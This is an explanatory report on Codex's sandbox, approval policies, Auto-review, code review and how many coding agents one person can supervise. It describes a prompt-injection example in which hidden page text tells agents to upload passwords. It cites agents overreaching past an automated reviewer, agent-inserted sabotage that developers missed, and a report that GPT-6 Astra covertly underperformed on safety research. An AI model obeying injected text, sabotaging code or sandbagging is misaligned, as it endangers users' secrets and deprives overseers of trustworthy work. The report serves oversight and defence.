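Codex has two separate controls over what agents may do without asking. The sandbox sets what a command can access, and the operating system enforces it. The approval policy sets when the agent has to stop and ask.

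The sandbox also restricts programs that the agent's commands start. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits them. If the upgrade agent runs the shop's tests and a badly written test tries to empty the programmer's photo folder, the sandbox blocks the deletion, even though neither the agent nor the programmer anticipated it.

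Codex had no sandbox for Windows when Wiesen joined the team in September 2025. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or let the agent run everything without approval. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes file and network limits that now work on macOS, Linux and Windows.

### The three sandbox modes

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes, and the table shows how each treats five actions. The entries for the first two modes apply under the usual approval policy, `on-request`, in which the agent asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox.

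| What the agent tries to do | Read-only | Workspace-write | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `orders.py` | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Edit `orders.py` | Asks first | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Run the shop's tests | Asks first | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Edit a file outside the workspace | Asks first | Asks first | Succeeds |
| Download a library | Asks first | Asks first | Succeeds |

The workspace is the folder where the agent is working, plus the computer's temporary folders. For a thread in a worktree, that folder is the worktree, so the export agent can't edit the upgrade's copy of the code without asking.

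Read-only mode suits questions and planning. Workspace-write mode is the usual choice for a project that uses Git. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex recommends read-only mode for a folder without Git, presumably because unwanted edits there are harder to undo.

Two other approval policies are common. Under `untrusted`, the agent asks before running any command outside a small set that Codex treats as safe, so it would need permission to run the tests even in workspace-write. Under `never`, the agent doesn't ask, and every "Asks first" in the table becomes "Fails". Full access combines `never` with no sandbox, which is why everything in the last column succeeds.

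Workspace-write restricts changes much more than reading. Wiesen says the default mode can read files almost anywhere on the computer, which would include the shop's `.env` file and the database password in it. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer way to set limits, still in beta, that can stop commands from reading such files. But the shop's tests need that password, so blocking `.env` would make them fail.

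Some folders inside the project also stay read-only, including `.codex`, which can contain the project's settings and command rules. Keeping `.codex` read-only stops an agent from loosening its own limits while it works.

### Why the agent searches a stored copy of the web

The app's launch limits on editing and network access correspond to `workspace-write` with `on-request`. Agents could still search the web, because search is a separate tool with its own setting. By default, it uses a cache, an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, instead of fetching live pages.

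Live pages are risky because a language model receives both instructions and information as text. Suppose the upgrade agent looks up how `pricelib2` rounds refunds and opens a page where someone has hidden an instruction, in white letters on a white background, telling AI agents to upload any passwords they find. A person would miss it, but the agent receives it with the rest of the page and might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

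The cache removes part of the risk because an attacker can't change a page and have the agent read the new version a minute later, or show the agent a different page from the one OpenAI stored. But the agent may still receive the hidden sentence if it was already there when OpenAI indexed the page, so OpenAI advises users to treat cached results as untrusted.

The cache also doesn't protect against text from other sources. The agent that analysed the shop's complaints read hundreds of help desk messages, which anyone could have sent. The network limit matters more here. If the agent tries to upload a password with a command, the sandbox blocks the connection and the programmer may see a strange approval request. Full access removes that protection and switches web search to live results by default.

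### From a blocked download to a saved rule

The upgrade agent can't test the shop with `pricelib2` until someone installs it. With the default settings, this might happen as follows:

1. The model requests `pip install pricelib2`, and the harness runs the command in the sandbox. The installer, pip, tries to contact the website that hosts Python libraries.
2. The sandbox blocks the connection. The installer prints an error and installs nothing.
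3. The harness adds the error to the thread. The model now requests permission to run the same command outside the sandbox, and the app shows the request to the programmer.
4. The programmer can refuse, approve the command once, or approve that type of command for the session. If they approve, the installer downloads the library and the agent carries on.

The programmer should read this request carefully, because a Python library can run its own code during installation. The approved command runs outside the sandbox, so that code can do almost anything the programmer can. The programmer should at least check the spelling of the library's name, because attackers publish harmful libraries under names that resemble popular ones.

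To avoid the same question next time, the programmer can save a rule in the format that OpenAI's *Rules* describes:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["pip", "install", "pricelib2"],
    decision = "allow",
    justification = "The shop's price library",
)
```

Codex compares each rule's pattern with the beginning of a command. If they match, an `allow` rule lets Codex run the command outside the sandbox without asking, a `prompt` rule makes it ask every time, and a `forbidden` rule blocks the command. When several rules match, the strictest one applies. Codex also splits simple chains of commands and checks each part, so permission to install a library doesn't extend to a deletion on the same line.

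Codex sometimes suggests a rule along with its request, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggested pattern carefully. Shorter patterns allow more:

| Pattern | What can run outside the sandbox without asking |
|---|---|
| `pip install pricelib2` | Installation of the price library |
| `pip install` | Installation of any library that anyone has published |
| `python` | Any Python program, including one the agent has just written |

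*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority of users" in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. The script that downloads the shop's complaints, for example, needs the network, so it triggers a request whenever it runs. A `python` rule stops those requests, but it also removes the sandbox from nearly everything else the agent might do in Python.

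A better solution keeps the script in the sandbox and opens a single address:

```
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "helpdesk.example.com" = "allow" }
```

The programmer needs both parts, because the first one alone gives commands the whole internet.

Saved rules are also easy to forget. When a user adds a command to the allowed list in the terminal version, Codex stores the rule in the user's personal settings, so it applies to later sessions and other projects. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the user trusts. Deleting old rules every month or so would limit this.

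### When five agents ask

Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval, or 7.2 per cent. Suppose each of the shop's agents takes 100 actions an hour, which is an invented figure:

| | One thread | Five threads |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 100 | 500 |
| Requests per hour | 7.2 | 36 |
| Average time between requests | 8 min 20 s | 1 min 40 s |
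| Requests in an eight-hour day | about 58 | 288 |

If the programmer spends 30 seconds on each request, answering five threads takes 18 minutes of every hour. The remaining 42 minutes are split into intervals of just over a minute, too short to review a long diff. Each request may also belong to a different task from the last, so before answering, the programmer has to remember why the export agent requested network access.

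Answering agents' requests in batches protects the programmer's time but leaves the agents idle. If the programmer checks every 15 minutes and requests come at regular intervals, each agent works for a little over eight minutes and then waits for almost seven.

OpenAI says the share of actions that need approval depends on the work and the sandbox settings. A project whose setup script has already installed the necessary libraries would produce fewer approval requests, but five threads would still produce about five times as many as one.

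People also read requests less carefully when there are more of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred. The first can read each request, but the second is tired by the three-hundredth harmless one and likely to approve a dangerous one as well. This is a thought experiment, but surveys of developers also suggest this effect.

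*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the danger may not be enough to prevent it. The sample wasn't representative and the developers described their own habits, but they had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

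In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A long series of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, so it is weak grounds for a permanent rule.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the harm in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. The study collected only cases of harm, so it doesn't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

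### Letting a model answer the requests

Trębacz and colleagues argue that interrupting users with too many approval requests makes Codex less safe, because frustrated users switch to full access, write broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. In late April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second agent answers the requests.

The sandbox stays the same. When the upgrade agent wants to run a command outside it, the reviewing agent receives a shortened record of the conversation and the exact request. It considers what the user asked for and how much damage the command could do. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that after a denial, the main agent must find a safer way or ask the user. The main agent also receives the reason for the denial and an instruction not to seek the same result indirectly. Three denials in a row end the turn.

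In OpenAI's example, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped for the user. At that rate, the shop's five threads would interrupt the programmer about once every seven hours.

An approval rate of 99 per cent could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that the reviewer was too lenient, so OpenAI also tested the reviewer on invented dangerous cases. It denied 90.3 per cent of the actions in which an agent went too far, for example by deleting something irreversibly or weakening security. It denied 99.3 per cent of the prompt injection attacks that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure falls to 90.2 per cent when attacks involving destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional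 misses minor.

About one in ten overreaching actions therefore got past the reviewer. OpenAI wrote the tests itself, and its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. The results are from April, with GPT-5.4 as the reviewing model. More powerful models did better in OpenAI's evaluations, so Auto-review may have improved since, but OpenAI doesn't consider it a guarantee of security.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often making users choose between constant permission requests and a model reviewer they can barely control. This criticism applies only partly to Codex, because OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy and users can replace it with their own text unless an administrator has set one. But users can't predict a model's decision from a written policy the way they can predict the effect of a rule.

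By September, according to OpenAI, users of the ChatGPT desktop app had to turn on Auto-review and full access in the settings before either appeared in the permissions menu. "Ask for approval" was always available.

### When users want to hear from an agent

Auto-review reduces the number of requests, but those that remain are still about commands, and many users would rather discuss the work itself. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

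The survey had only 21 respondents, 20 of them with at least eight years of programming experience, so beginners might answer differently. Still, pausing at a milestone is different from pausing because a download is blocked. In the upgrade, the milestone might come when the agent has listed every use of the old library and is about to start editing. The approval policy doesn't create that pause, but the programmer can ask for it in the prompt or use plan mode.

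Of the 21, thirteen named subtle bugs that slip past review as a leading concern, and ten named security vulnerabilities. Neither the sandbox nor Auto-review addresses these subtle bugs. The upgrade agent caused the shop's refund fault by editing code in its own workspace, which it could do without asking.

Shukla and colleagues built an agent, also called Hedwig, that learns from a developer's past approvals when to ask. In a small test with simulated developers, it caught all four changes that a cautious developer would have wanted to see, but also made two unnecessary stops. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was given the same preferences in written instructions and caught two of the four. With a more relaxed developer, however, Hedwig made four unnecessary stops. Learned preferences can also preserve bad habits. If the shop's programmer has been approving downloads without reading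 them, an agent like this may learn to stop asking about downloads.

### Scheduled runs

According to OpenAI, automations use the `never` approval policy where the organisation allows it, because nobody may be there to answer a request. The sandbox then becomes the main limit on what they can do.

In read-only mode, the agent on the nightly bug hunt can't save a fix. In workspace-write mode, it can fix a bug and run the tests, but it can't download anything. With full access, it can use the network and change any file the programmer can, with nobody watching, so OpenAI recommends workspace-write with rules that allow the few commands that need more access.

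Those rules also apply at night, including a `python` rule that the programmer accepted while busy. Auto-review doesn't help because it only handles approval requests, and a run under `never` doesn't make any.

### What administrators can forbid

A company may not want each programmer to make these choices alone. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains how an administrator can set requirements that users can't override:

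```
allowed_approval_policies = ["on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]
```

These lines forbid the `never` policy, full access and live web search. An administrator can also stop agents from reading certain files and make Auto-review compulsory. Administrators' command rules can only forbid a command or make agents ask before running it, so they can't loosen a user's limits.

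If a company forbids `never`, automations follow the approval behaviour of the user's chosen mode instead. A nightly run might then stop and wait for approval, so a company that relies on such runs may prefer to allow `never` and keep the sandbox strict.

OpenAI applies many of these limits to its own staff's agents. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company restricts them to read-only and workspace-write, and to cached web search. Commands can reach an approved list of websites, and unfamiliar sites need approval. Rules allow common harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request, and Auto-review handles requests to leave the sandbox. By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens OpenAI's staff used in the app.

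OpenAI also keeps logs of prompts, approval decisions and blocked connections. When security software flags something unusual, another AI agent reads the logs and sends its analysis to the security team. The web shop's programmer could copy most of the settings in an afternoon but would have to read the logs alone.

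## How the work is reviewed, and how many agents one person can supervise

An agent can stay within its permissions and still write faulty code, as the upgrade agent did with the web shop's refunds. Someone has to check the result, and the time this takes limits how many agents one person can supervise.

### Commenting on a diff

Suppose the programmer starts a thread to repair the refunds. The agent reports that it has added the missing rounding option and a test, and that all the tests pass. The programmer opens the review pane, where the app displays the diff, and finds three changes in different places:

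```
 def refund_total(refund):
-    return pricelib.total(refund.prices)
+    return pricelib.total(refund.prices, rounding="old")

 def refund_subject(refund):
-    return f"Refund for order {refund.number}"
+    return f"Good news about order {refund.number}!"

+def test_refund_keeps_cents():
+    assert refund_total(refund_of(20.00)) == 20.00
```

The new option in `refund_total` fixes the bug. The agent also changed the subject line of the refund emails, which nobody asked for. The test would pass even with the old bug, which dropped the cents, because it uses a refund of exactly $20.

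With the controls that OpenAI's *Review* describes, the programmer could deal with this diff as follows:

1. They check what the pane is displaying. They can switch from the uncommitted changes to all changes on the branch, or to those from the agent's last turn.
2. They move the pointer over the line with the $20 refund, click the plus sign and write: "Use $19.99. A $20 refund passes even with the old fault."
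3. They revert the subject line. The app can revert the whole diff, one file or one hunk, which is a block of neighbouring changed lines.
4. They send a message in the thread, because comments alone don't tell the agent what to do with them. OpenAI suggests "Address the inline comments and keep the scope minimal."
5. When the agent finishes, they switch to the last turn's changes and read the new test.
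6. They stage the changes they want to keep, which selects them for the next commit, and then commit.

A comment on a line gives the agent the location along with the instruction, so the programmer doesn't have to describe which test they mean. After a small correction, they can view just the changes from the last turn instead of rereading everything. But a correction can break something they approved earlier, so it is worth rereading the full diff before committing.

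The programmer can also catch a weak test like this one without reading it closely, by having the agent run it on the code from before the repair. A useful test fails on that code, but the $20 test would pass.

The pane works only for projects in Git. It can also show colleagues' comments on a pull request beside the diff, if the programmer has installed GitHub's command-line program and signed in. The programmer can then ask the agent to address particular comments, check the new diff and push the result without leaving the app.

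### Having a model review the code

Before reading a diff, the programmer can have Codex review it by typing `/review`. According to OpenAI, the review can cover the uncommitted changes, a single commit, or everything that differs from a base branch such as `main`. The programmer can also write their own instructions for the review. The findings appear in the review pane as comments on the relevant lines.

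Custom instructions are useful because a diff doesn't contain the reason for a change. A reviewing agent that sees only the refund diff can't tell whether the shop wanted a new subject line. The programmer could write: "The task was to restore the cents in refunds. List any change that goes beyond it." A team that wants the same checks in every review can keep them in `code_review.md` and mention that file in `AGENTS.md`.

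Codex can also review pull requests on GitHub. Someone on the team sets up Codex cloud and turns on code review for the repository. After that, a comment containing `@codex review` starts a review, or Codex can review every new pull request automatically. On GitHub, OpenAI limits its comments to problems it rates P0 or P1, so that people see only the high-priority risks. Teams can add their own guidelines to AGENTS.md:

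```
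## Review guidelines
Check that every price and refund keeps its cents.
```

The limit makes people more likely to read the comments that appear, but a pull request without comments may still contain faults that Codex missed or rated as minor.

OpenAI says Codex reviews all of the company's pull requests, but that doesn't show how many faults the reviews catch.

### Too much code to review

In Every's *Transcript* of its February interview with the Codex team, Thibault Sottiaux called verification the next bottleneck, because agents could now write code faster than people could check that it was correct. Members of the team, including Andrew Ambrosino, who works on the app, were complaining that they had too much to review.

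Part of the trouble is that programmers review code twice. They first read what their own agent wrote, then the pull requests of colleagues, whose agents are just as productive. If everyone on a team doubles their output, each person has twice as much to read in both rounds.

Sottiaux gave the example of a plan someone had made, from screenshots and a description, for rebuilding the Codex app. Models could reproduce 95 per cent of the features from the plan, but a person would still need a long time to click through the copy and check, say, that each button in the settings worked.

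Ambrosino suggested checking more of the program's behaviour and less of its code. The team had skills that let Codex run the app, click around in it, take screenshots and add them to a pull request. For the refund repair, one screenshot could show a refund of $19 before the change and another could show $19.99 after it. A colleague can compare those in seconds. But the screenshots cover only the cases the agent tried, so they would be weak evidence about refunds in another currency.

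Sottiaux also expected faster models to help people understand code someone else had written, but added, "You cannot delegate understanding." A model can explain the refund code to the programmer, but the programmer still needs time to absorb the explanation.

### Whether models review better than people

By September, Sottiaux was making a much stronger claim, that models were superhuman at reviewing code for both security and correctness. 龙 reports this in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, based on an interview on the podcast *The Pragmatic Engineer*. Sottiaux said models could follow a change through several layers of dependent code and find logical errors that would take a person hours to locate. At OpenAI, an automatic security check covered every pull request and blocked the merge if it found a problem. Sottiaux thought people should save their attention for discussing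 what a change is for and whether it is worth making.

To test this claim, researchers would have people and models review the same changes. The evidence here is less direct.

Some of the evidence suggests that people often review code poorly. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed it. A model doesn't get bored, so it could review code better than a tired person without being especially good at it.

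Other evidence suggests that models miss a lot. *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a March benchmark, c-CRAB, in which reviewing agents covered only about 40 per cent of the tasks. This result doesn't refute Sottiaux, because OpenAI released stronger models between March and September, and the figure comes without a human score for comparison.

Vaughan discusses the benchmark alongside a June paper by Monperrus, who argues that agents can fulfil all five traditional goals of code review and that mandatory human review is a dead end. An agent can meet some of these goals alone, such as finding defects and enforcing a consistent style. Passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes are harder to delegate, because if an agent reviews the refund repair and nobody reads it, no colleague learns how refunds work.

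In *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, Caridad (2026) tested models on 500 pull requests written by Claude Code and 500 written by Codex, and reached the conclusion in the title. Caridad works for Greptile, which sells a code reviewer that uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the result suits the company. If the conclusion is right, people who have Codex review its own code can cheaply avoid the problem by having another company's model do a second review.

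OpenAI has also published a customer story about Datadog, whose software alerts companies when their systems fail. Datadog uses Codex to review code and values it more for preventing failures than for saving time. OpenAI chose this example to promote the product, but it fits Sottiaux's description, since a person needs a long time to work out how one change affects many connected systems.

Automatic review can be worthwhile even if models are no better than people at reviewing code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which Sottiaux co-wrote with Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), argues more modestly that agents produce more code than people can check thoroughly, so OpenAI needs another check. OpenAI uses automatic review alongside monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions. The shop's programmer could reasonably have a model review everything and still read each line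 that affects what customers pay.

### How many agents one person can keep busy

Research on controlling several robots offers a way to estimate how many agents a person can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced a measure called fan-out in 2003, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Applied to agents, it is:

```
                     time an agent can work alone
agents per person = ------------------------------ + 1
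                     attention it needs each time
```

Suppose an agent works alone for 15 minutes, and the programmer then spends five minutes reviewing the result and writing the next prompt. The formula gives 15 ÷ 5 + 1 = 4 agents.

The programmer would spend minutes 0 to 5 on the login thread, 5 to 10 on the export, 10 to 15 on the upgrade and 15 to 20 on the refunds. At minute 20 the login agent has worked alone for 15 minutes and needs attention again, so a fifth agent would have to wait. The "+ 1" in the formula is the agent the programmer is currently dealing with.

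If each agent can work alone for only five minutes and still needs five minutes of attention, the result is 5 ÷ 5 + 1 = 2 agents.

A faster model can have this effect because it finishes the same job sooner, while the person needs as long as before to review it. Sottiaux told Every in February that he used to start four tasks of 10 to 15 minutes each and come back to them later. With the new, faster model, he multitasked less and found it easier to concentrate.

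He didn't necessarily get less done. In both examples each job takes five minutes of attention, so a fully occupied programmer completes 12 jobs an hour with either four slow agents or two fast ones, but has fewer threads to keep in mind with two. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of productivity, and reducing the attention each job needs would help more than opening another thread.

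Most of that attention goes to reading. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that people read 20 to 40 lines of code a minute when they are concentrating, while agents write 140 to 200. At those speeds, a diff of 200 lines takes between five and ten minutes to read. The table shows how much this changes the result:

| Situation | Agent works alone | Attention needed | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
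| A 200-line diff, read quickly | 15 min | 5 min | 4 |
| The same diff from a faster model | 5 min | 5 min | 2 |
| The same diff from the slower model, read carefully | 15 min | 10 min | 2.5 |
| An 800-line diff, read quickly | 60 min | 20 min | 4 |

The last row shows that longer runs don't automatically let one person supervise more agents. If an agent works alone for four times as long and produces four times as much code, the programmer has four times as much to read and can still supervise only the same number of agents. That number rises only when review time falls relative to the time the agent spent working.

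### What the formula leaves out

The programmer has to remember what a thread is about before reviewing it. If that takes two minutes each time, each agent needs seven minutes instead of five, and the formula gives 15 ÷ 7 + 1, or just over three agents. Remembering may also take longer with more threads, because the programmer returns to each one after a longer gap.

The formula also doesn't account for several agents needing attention at the same time. If all four finish at once, the programmer reviews one immediately and the others wait 5, 10 and 15 minutes. Requests for approval add to the queue and can arrive while the programmer is halfway through a diff.

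Two agents' work may also have to fit together. When the programmer merged the export and the upgrade, they had to spend time on a problem that belonged to neither thread alone. Any two threads might conflict, so going from two threads to four raises the number of pairs that might conflict from one to six.

All of these make the formula's answer too high. However, the formula estimates how many agents a person can keep constantly busy, and people don't always need to keep every agent busy. The drawback of an idle agent is mostly delay. If the login repair can wait until after lunch, the programmer can start ten agents and review their work one by one. Total output still depends on how fast the programmer reviews.

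Finally, the formula doesn't measure whether the programmer reviews the work well enough. A programmer who approves every diff after 30 seconds could keep 31 agents busy if each job takes an agent 15 minutes.

### ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, studied how people supervise several coding agents, first in interviews and then in an experiment. They published the results in September 2026.

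In June they interviewed 14 people at their own organisation who regularly ran several agents at once. Most usually ran two to four sessions, including eight who usually ran three. At their peak, most had run between three and eight at once, although one person had used the cloud to spread small, separate problems across 20 sessions. These numbers are close to what the formula gives for short jobs, but the interviewees were experienced enthusiasts, and half were research interns.

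They mainly started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. One said that with five or six running, "it really becomes like you're doing full-time coding again", because there was always a question to answer or an agent to redirect. Another had forgotten what they had told an agent by the time they returned to its window.

The researchers grouped what these people did into five practices, with initials that spell PILOT:

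- **Planning:** People decided what could run in parallel and prepared instructions. Many chose one main task to watch closely.
- **Isolating:** Eleven of the 14 divided their work so that agents wouldn't interfere with each other. One had found that overlapping work took longer to reconcile than doing the jobs one after another.
- **Logging:** Seven kept notes in files, so they could recover the state of a task without reading the whole session.
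- **Observing:** Ten arranged their screens so they could see every active session at a glance.
- **Triaging:** People looked for agents that had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unusually long. They most often missed the questions and errors, so agents sat idle.

The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a web program that runs alongside existing coding agents. It has a planning page, automatic logs and a dashboard. The planning page identifies which tasks depend on each other and warns when two will change the same file. At the web shop, it could have warned the programmer in advance that the export and the upgrade would both change `orders.py`. The dashboard shows each agent's state, and an agent's card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer.

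In August, 16 other developers from the company tested ParallelPilot. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each spent 20 minutes on a project with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes on a different project without it. They used GitHub Copilot in both cases, and without ParallelPilot they could still plan, take notes and create worktrees. The researchers varied the order and which project was done with ParallelPilot, so that practice or an easier project wouldn't favour either condition.

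Each project had six tickets, which are written descriptions of small jobs. Two tickets changed the same file, two depended on each other, and two were independent. These were the average results:

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
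| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control of the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

With ParallelPilot, participants completed 63 per cent more tickets per minute and ran about one more agent at the busiest point. They also spent less effort keeping track, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup. The small differences in control and redirecting were not statistically significant, but 16 participants may have been too few to detect a modest improvement.

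The interviews afterwards help explain why people could notice more without feeling more in control. People can learn from an alert that an agent has stopped, but they need to understand its code to tell it what to do next. Some participants had built up that understanding while checking each session by hand, which ParallelPilot made unnecessary. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another ended up "not thinking as hard". Asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

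The 63 per cent gain leaves out the slowest part of the job, because participants didn't have to review code, handle pull requests or merge anything. The researchers checked that the code contained the changes for each ticket, but they didn't measure how well participants verified the work. If each ticket had also needed five minutes of review, the gain would probably have been much smaller. Twenty minutes is also too short for people to forget what they asked an agent to do, as they might after an hour.

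The researchers tested ParallelPilot as a whole, so they can't say which part helped most. They didn't test the Codex app, which has its own notifications and task list. Their result suggests that displays of that kind may help, as may a planning view that compares tasks before they start.

### How developers check an agent's work

Two other studies published in 2026 looked more closely at what developers do when they supervise an agent.

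*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, before the Codex app existed. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks.

The developers supervised agents at four points: by setting limits and standing instructions in advance, by planning the task with the agent, by watching it work, and by reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents work, and the researchers suspect that this was because small tasks finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. One developer found that an agent seldom recovered from a correction halfway through, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Codex has since gained better ways to steer an agent during a run.

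Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Another said each correction meant reviewing everything again. Some still read every line when the code belonged to a larger system, but many took shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four of them, and the upgrade agent's refund fault could have slipped past each one:

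| Shortcut | Why it could miss the refund fault |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work | The plan could include the rounding option even though the agent forgot it |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is right | No test covered a refund with cents |
| Skimming the code and the agent's summary | The changed line looks correct without the option |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The programmer didn't know the new library |

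The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is fair, but some shortcuts are easier to improve than others. Programmers can rely more on passing tests if they review the tests themselves, which are often shorter than the code. Skimming is harder to make safer. Developers who don't know a subject sometimes give the same prompt to two different agents and trust the answer if both agree, although two models can make the same mistake.

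In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work instead of relying only on their descriptions. Each developer brought a task from a real project and spent about 40 minutes on it with their usual agent, thinking aloud. Eight used Codex. All 19 then drew diagrams of how they had supervised the agent.

The researchers compared the diagrams with an older account of how people supervise machines such as autopilots, and identified seven stages. A developer plans, then monitors the agent or waits for it, and reviews the result. If something is wrong, they either instruct the agent again or fix it by hand. Sometimes they also update lasting material such as AGENTS.md to help the next task go better.

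Waiting is the most relevant stage for someone with several agents. Developers treated it as separate from monitoring because their attention was elsewhere while waiting. One used the time to plan and start another task, while another sometimes watched YouTube. Only starting another task turns the time an agent works alone into more work, as the fan-out formula requires.

Park and colleagues then analysed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, with almost 13,000 comments. In the first 30, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 were about reviewing and only 73 about monitoring. This fits the earlier finding that developers check results more than they watch agents work, but it doesn't show how they divide their time, because people talk most about what gives them trouble.

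Reviewing was also the stage developers most often handed to other agents. Some had models from different companies check each other's work. Others ran separate reviews for security, gaps in the tests and needless complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce vague advice. Several read the code themselves after the agents had dealt with the obvious mistakes.

Developers made small edits themselves when explaining them to an agent would have taken longer, and one occasionally rewrote a risky function by hand "to keep the map in my head". Occasional rewrites like this might also help the participants in the ParallelPilot experiment who felt they were losing touch with the code.

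Neither study measured which practices lead to fewer faults. Park and colleagues also chose the discussions with the most passages about supervision, so their sample over-represents people who think carefully about it.

### What a finished result leaves out

A diff contains only the lines that an agent changed. If the upgrade agent had overlooked a file that still uses the old library's `add` function, that file wouldn't appear in the diff, and the programmer could read every line of it without finding the problem. They would have to search the rest of the repository:

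```
git grep "pricelib.add"
```

It is harder to judge effort from a result. Suppose an agent has to make the orders page load faster and reports that it tried four approaches, none of which helped. The task may be that difficult, or the agent may have given up on an approach that was working. The files look the same in both cases, but the thread gives the programmer more evidence because it includes the commands the agent ran and their output.

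OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had matched tasks to compare, but a programmer reviewing a single result usually has only that result.

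## How the workflow differs from earlier versions of Codex

Programmers supervised coding agents before the Codex app existed. In 2025 OpenAI released Codex for the terminal, the cloud and code editors, and some people ran several agents at once. The app mainly changed how much of the surrounding work they had to do themselves.

### The CLI

OpenAI released the Codex CLI in April 2025. The agent ran on the user's computer, in the folder where the user started it, and its commands and messages appeared in the terminal window. To correct it, the user stopped it and typed a new prompt. The agent edited the user's files directly, so there was nothing to collect at the end.

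OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented the CLI as a tool for pairing, in which a programmer and an agent work on one job together. That suits the login repair, but to run a second agent safely, the programmer had to make another copy of the code.

### Codex cloud

Codex cloud followed on 16 May 2025, and OpenAI designed it for parallel work from the start. Users opened it from the ChatGPT sidebar, typed a prompt, and clicked "Code" to assign a task or "Ask" to ask a question about the code. Each task ran on OpenAI's machines in its own container, a sealed-off environment with a copy of the repository. OpenAI recommended giving well-defined tasks to several agents at once.

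Most tasks took between one and 30 minutes, and users could watch the agent's progress during that time. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, put the usual wait for a diff at about eight to ten minutes. The agent linked the statements in its reply to terminal logs and test results, so users could check what it had done. They could then ask for revisions, open a pull request or bring the changes into their own copy of the code.

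In some ways this kept tasks apart better than worktrees do. For example, two copies of the web shop in separate containers can use the same port without conflict. The agents also kept working when the user's laptop was closed. OpenAI predicted that this way of working would become "the de facto way engineers produce high-quality code".

### Why Codex cloud found few outside users

Codex cloud did well inside OpenAI, but people outside the company praised it more than they used it. *How Codex Happened*, an October 2026 report for which Every's Dan Shipper interviewed six people who had worked on Codex, explains why. *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese summary of the report, lists several causes.

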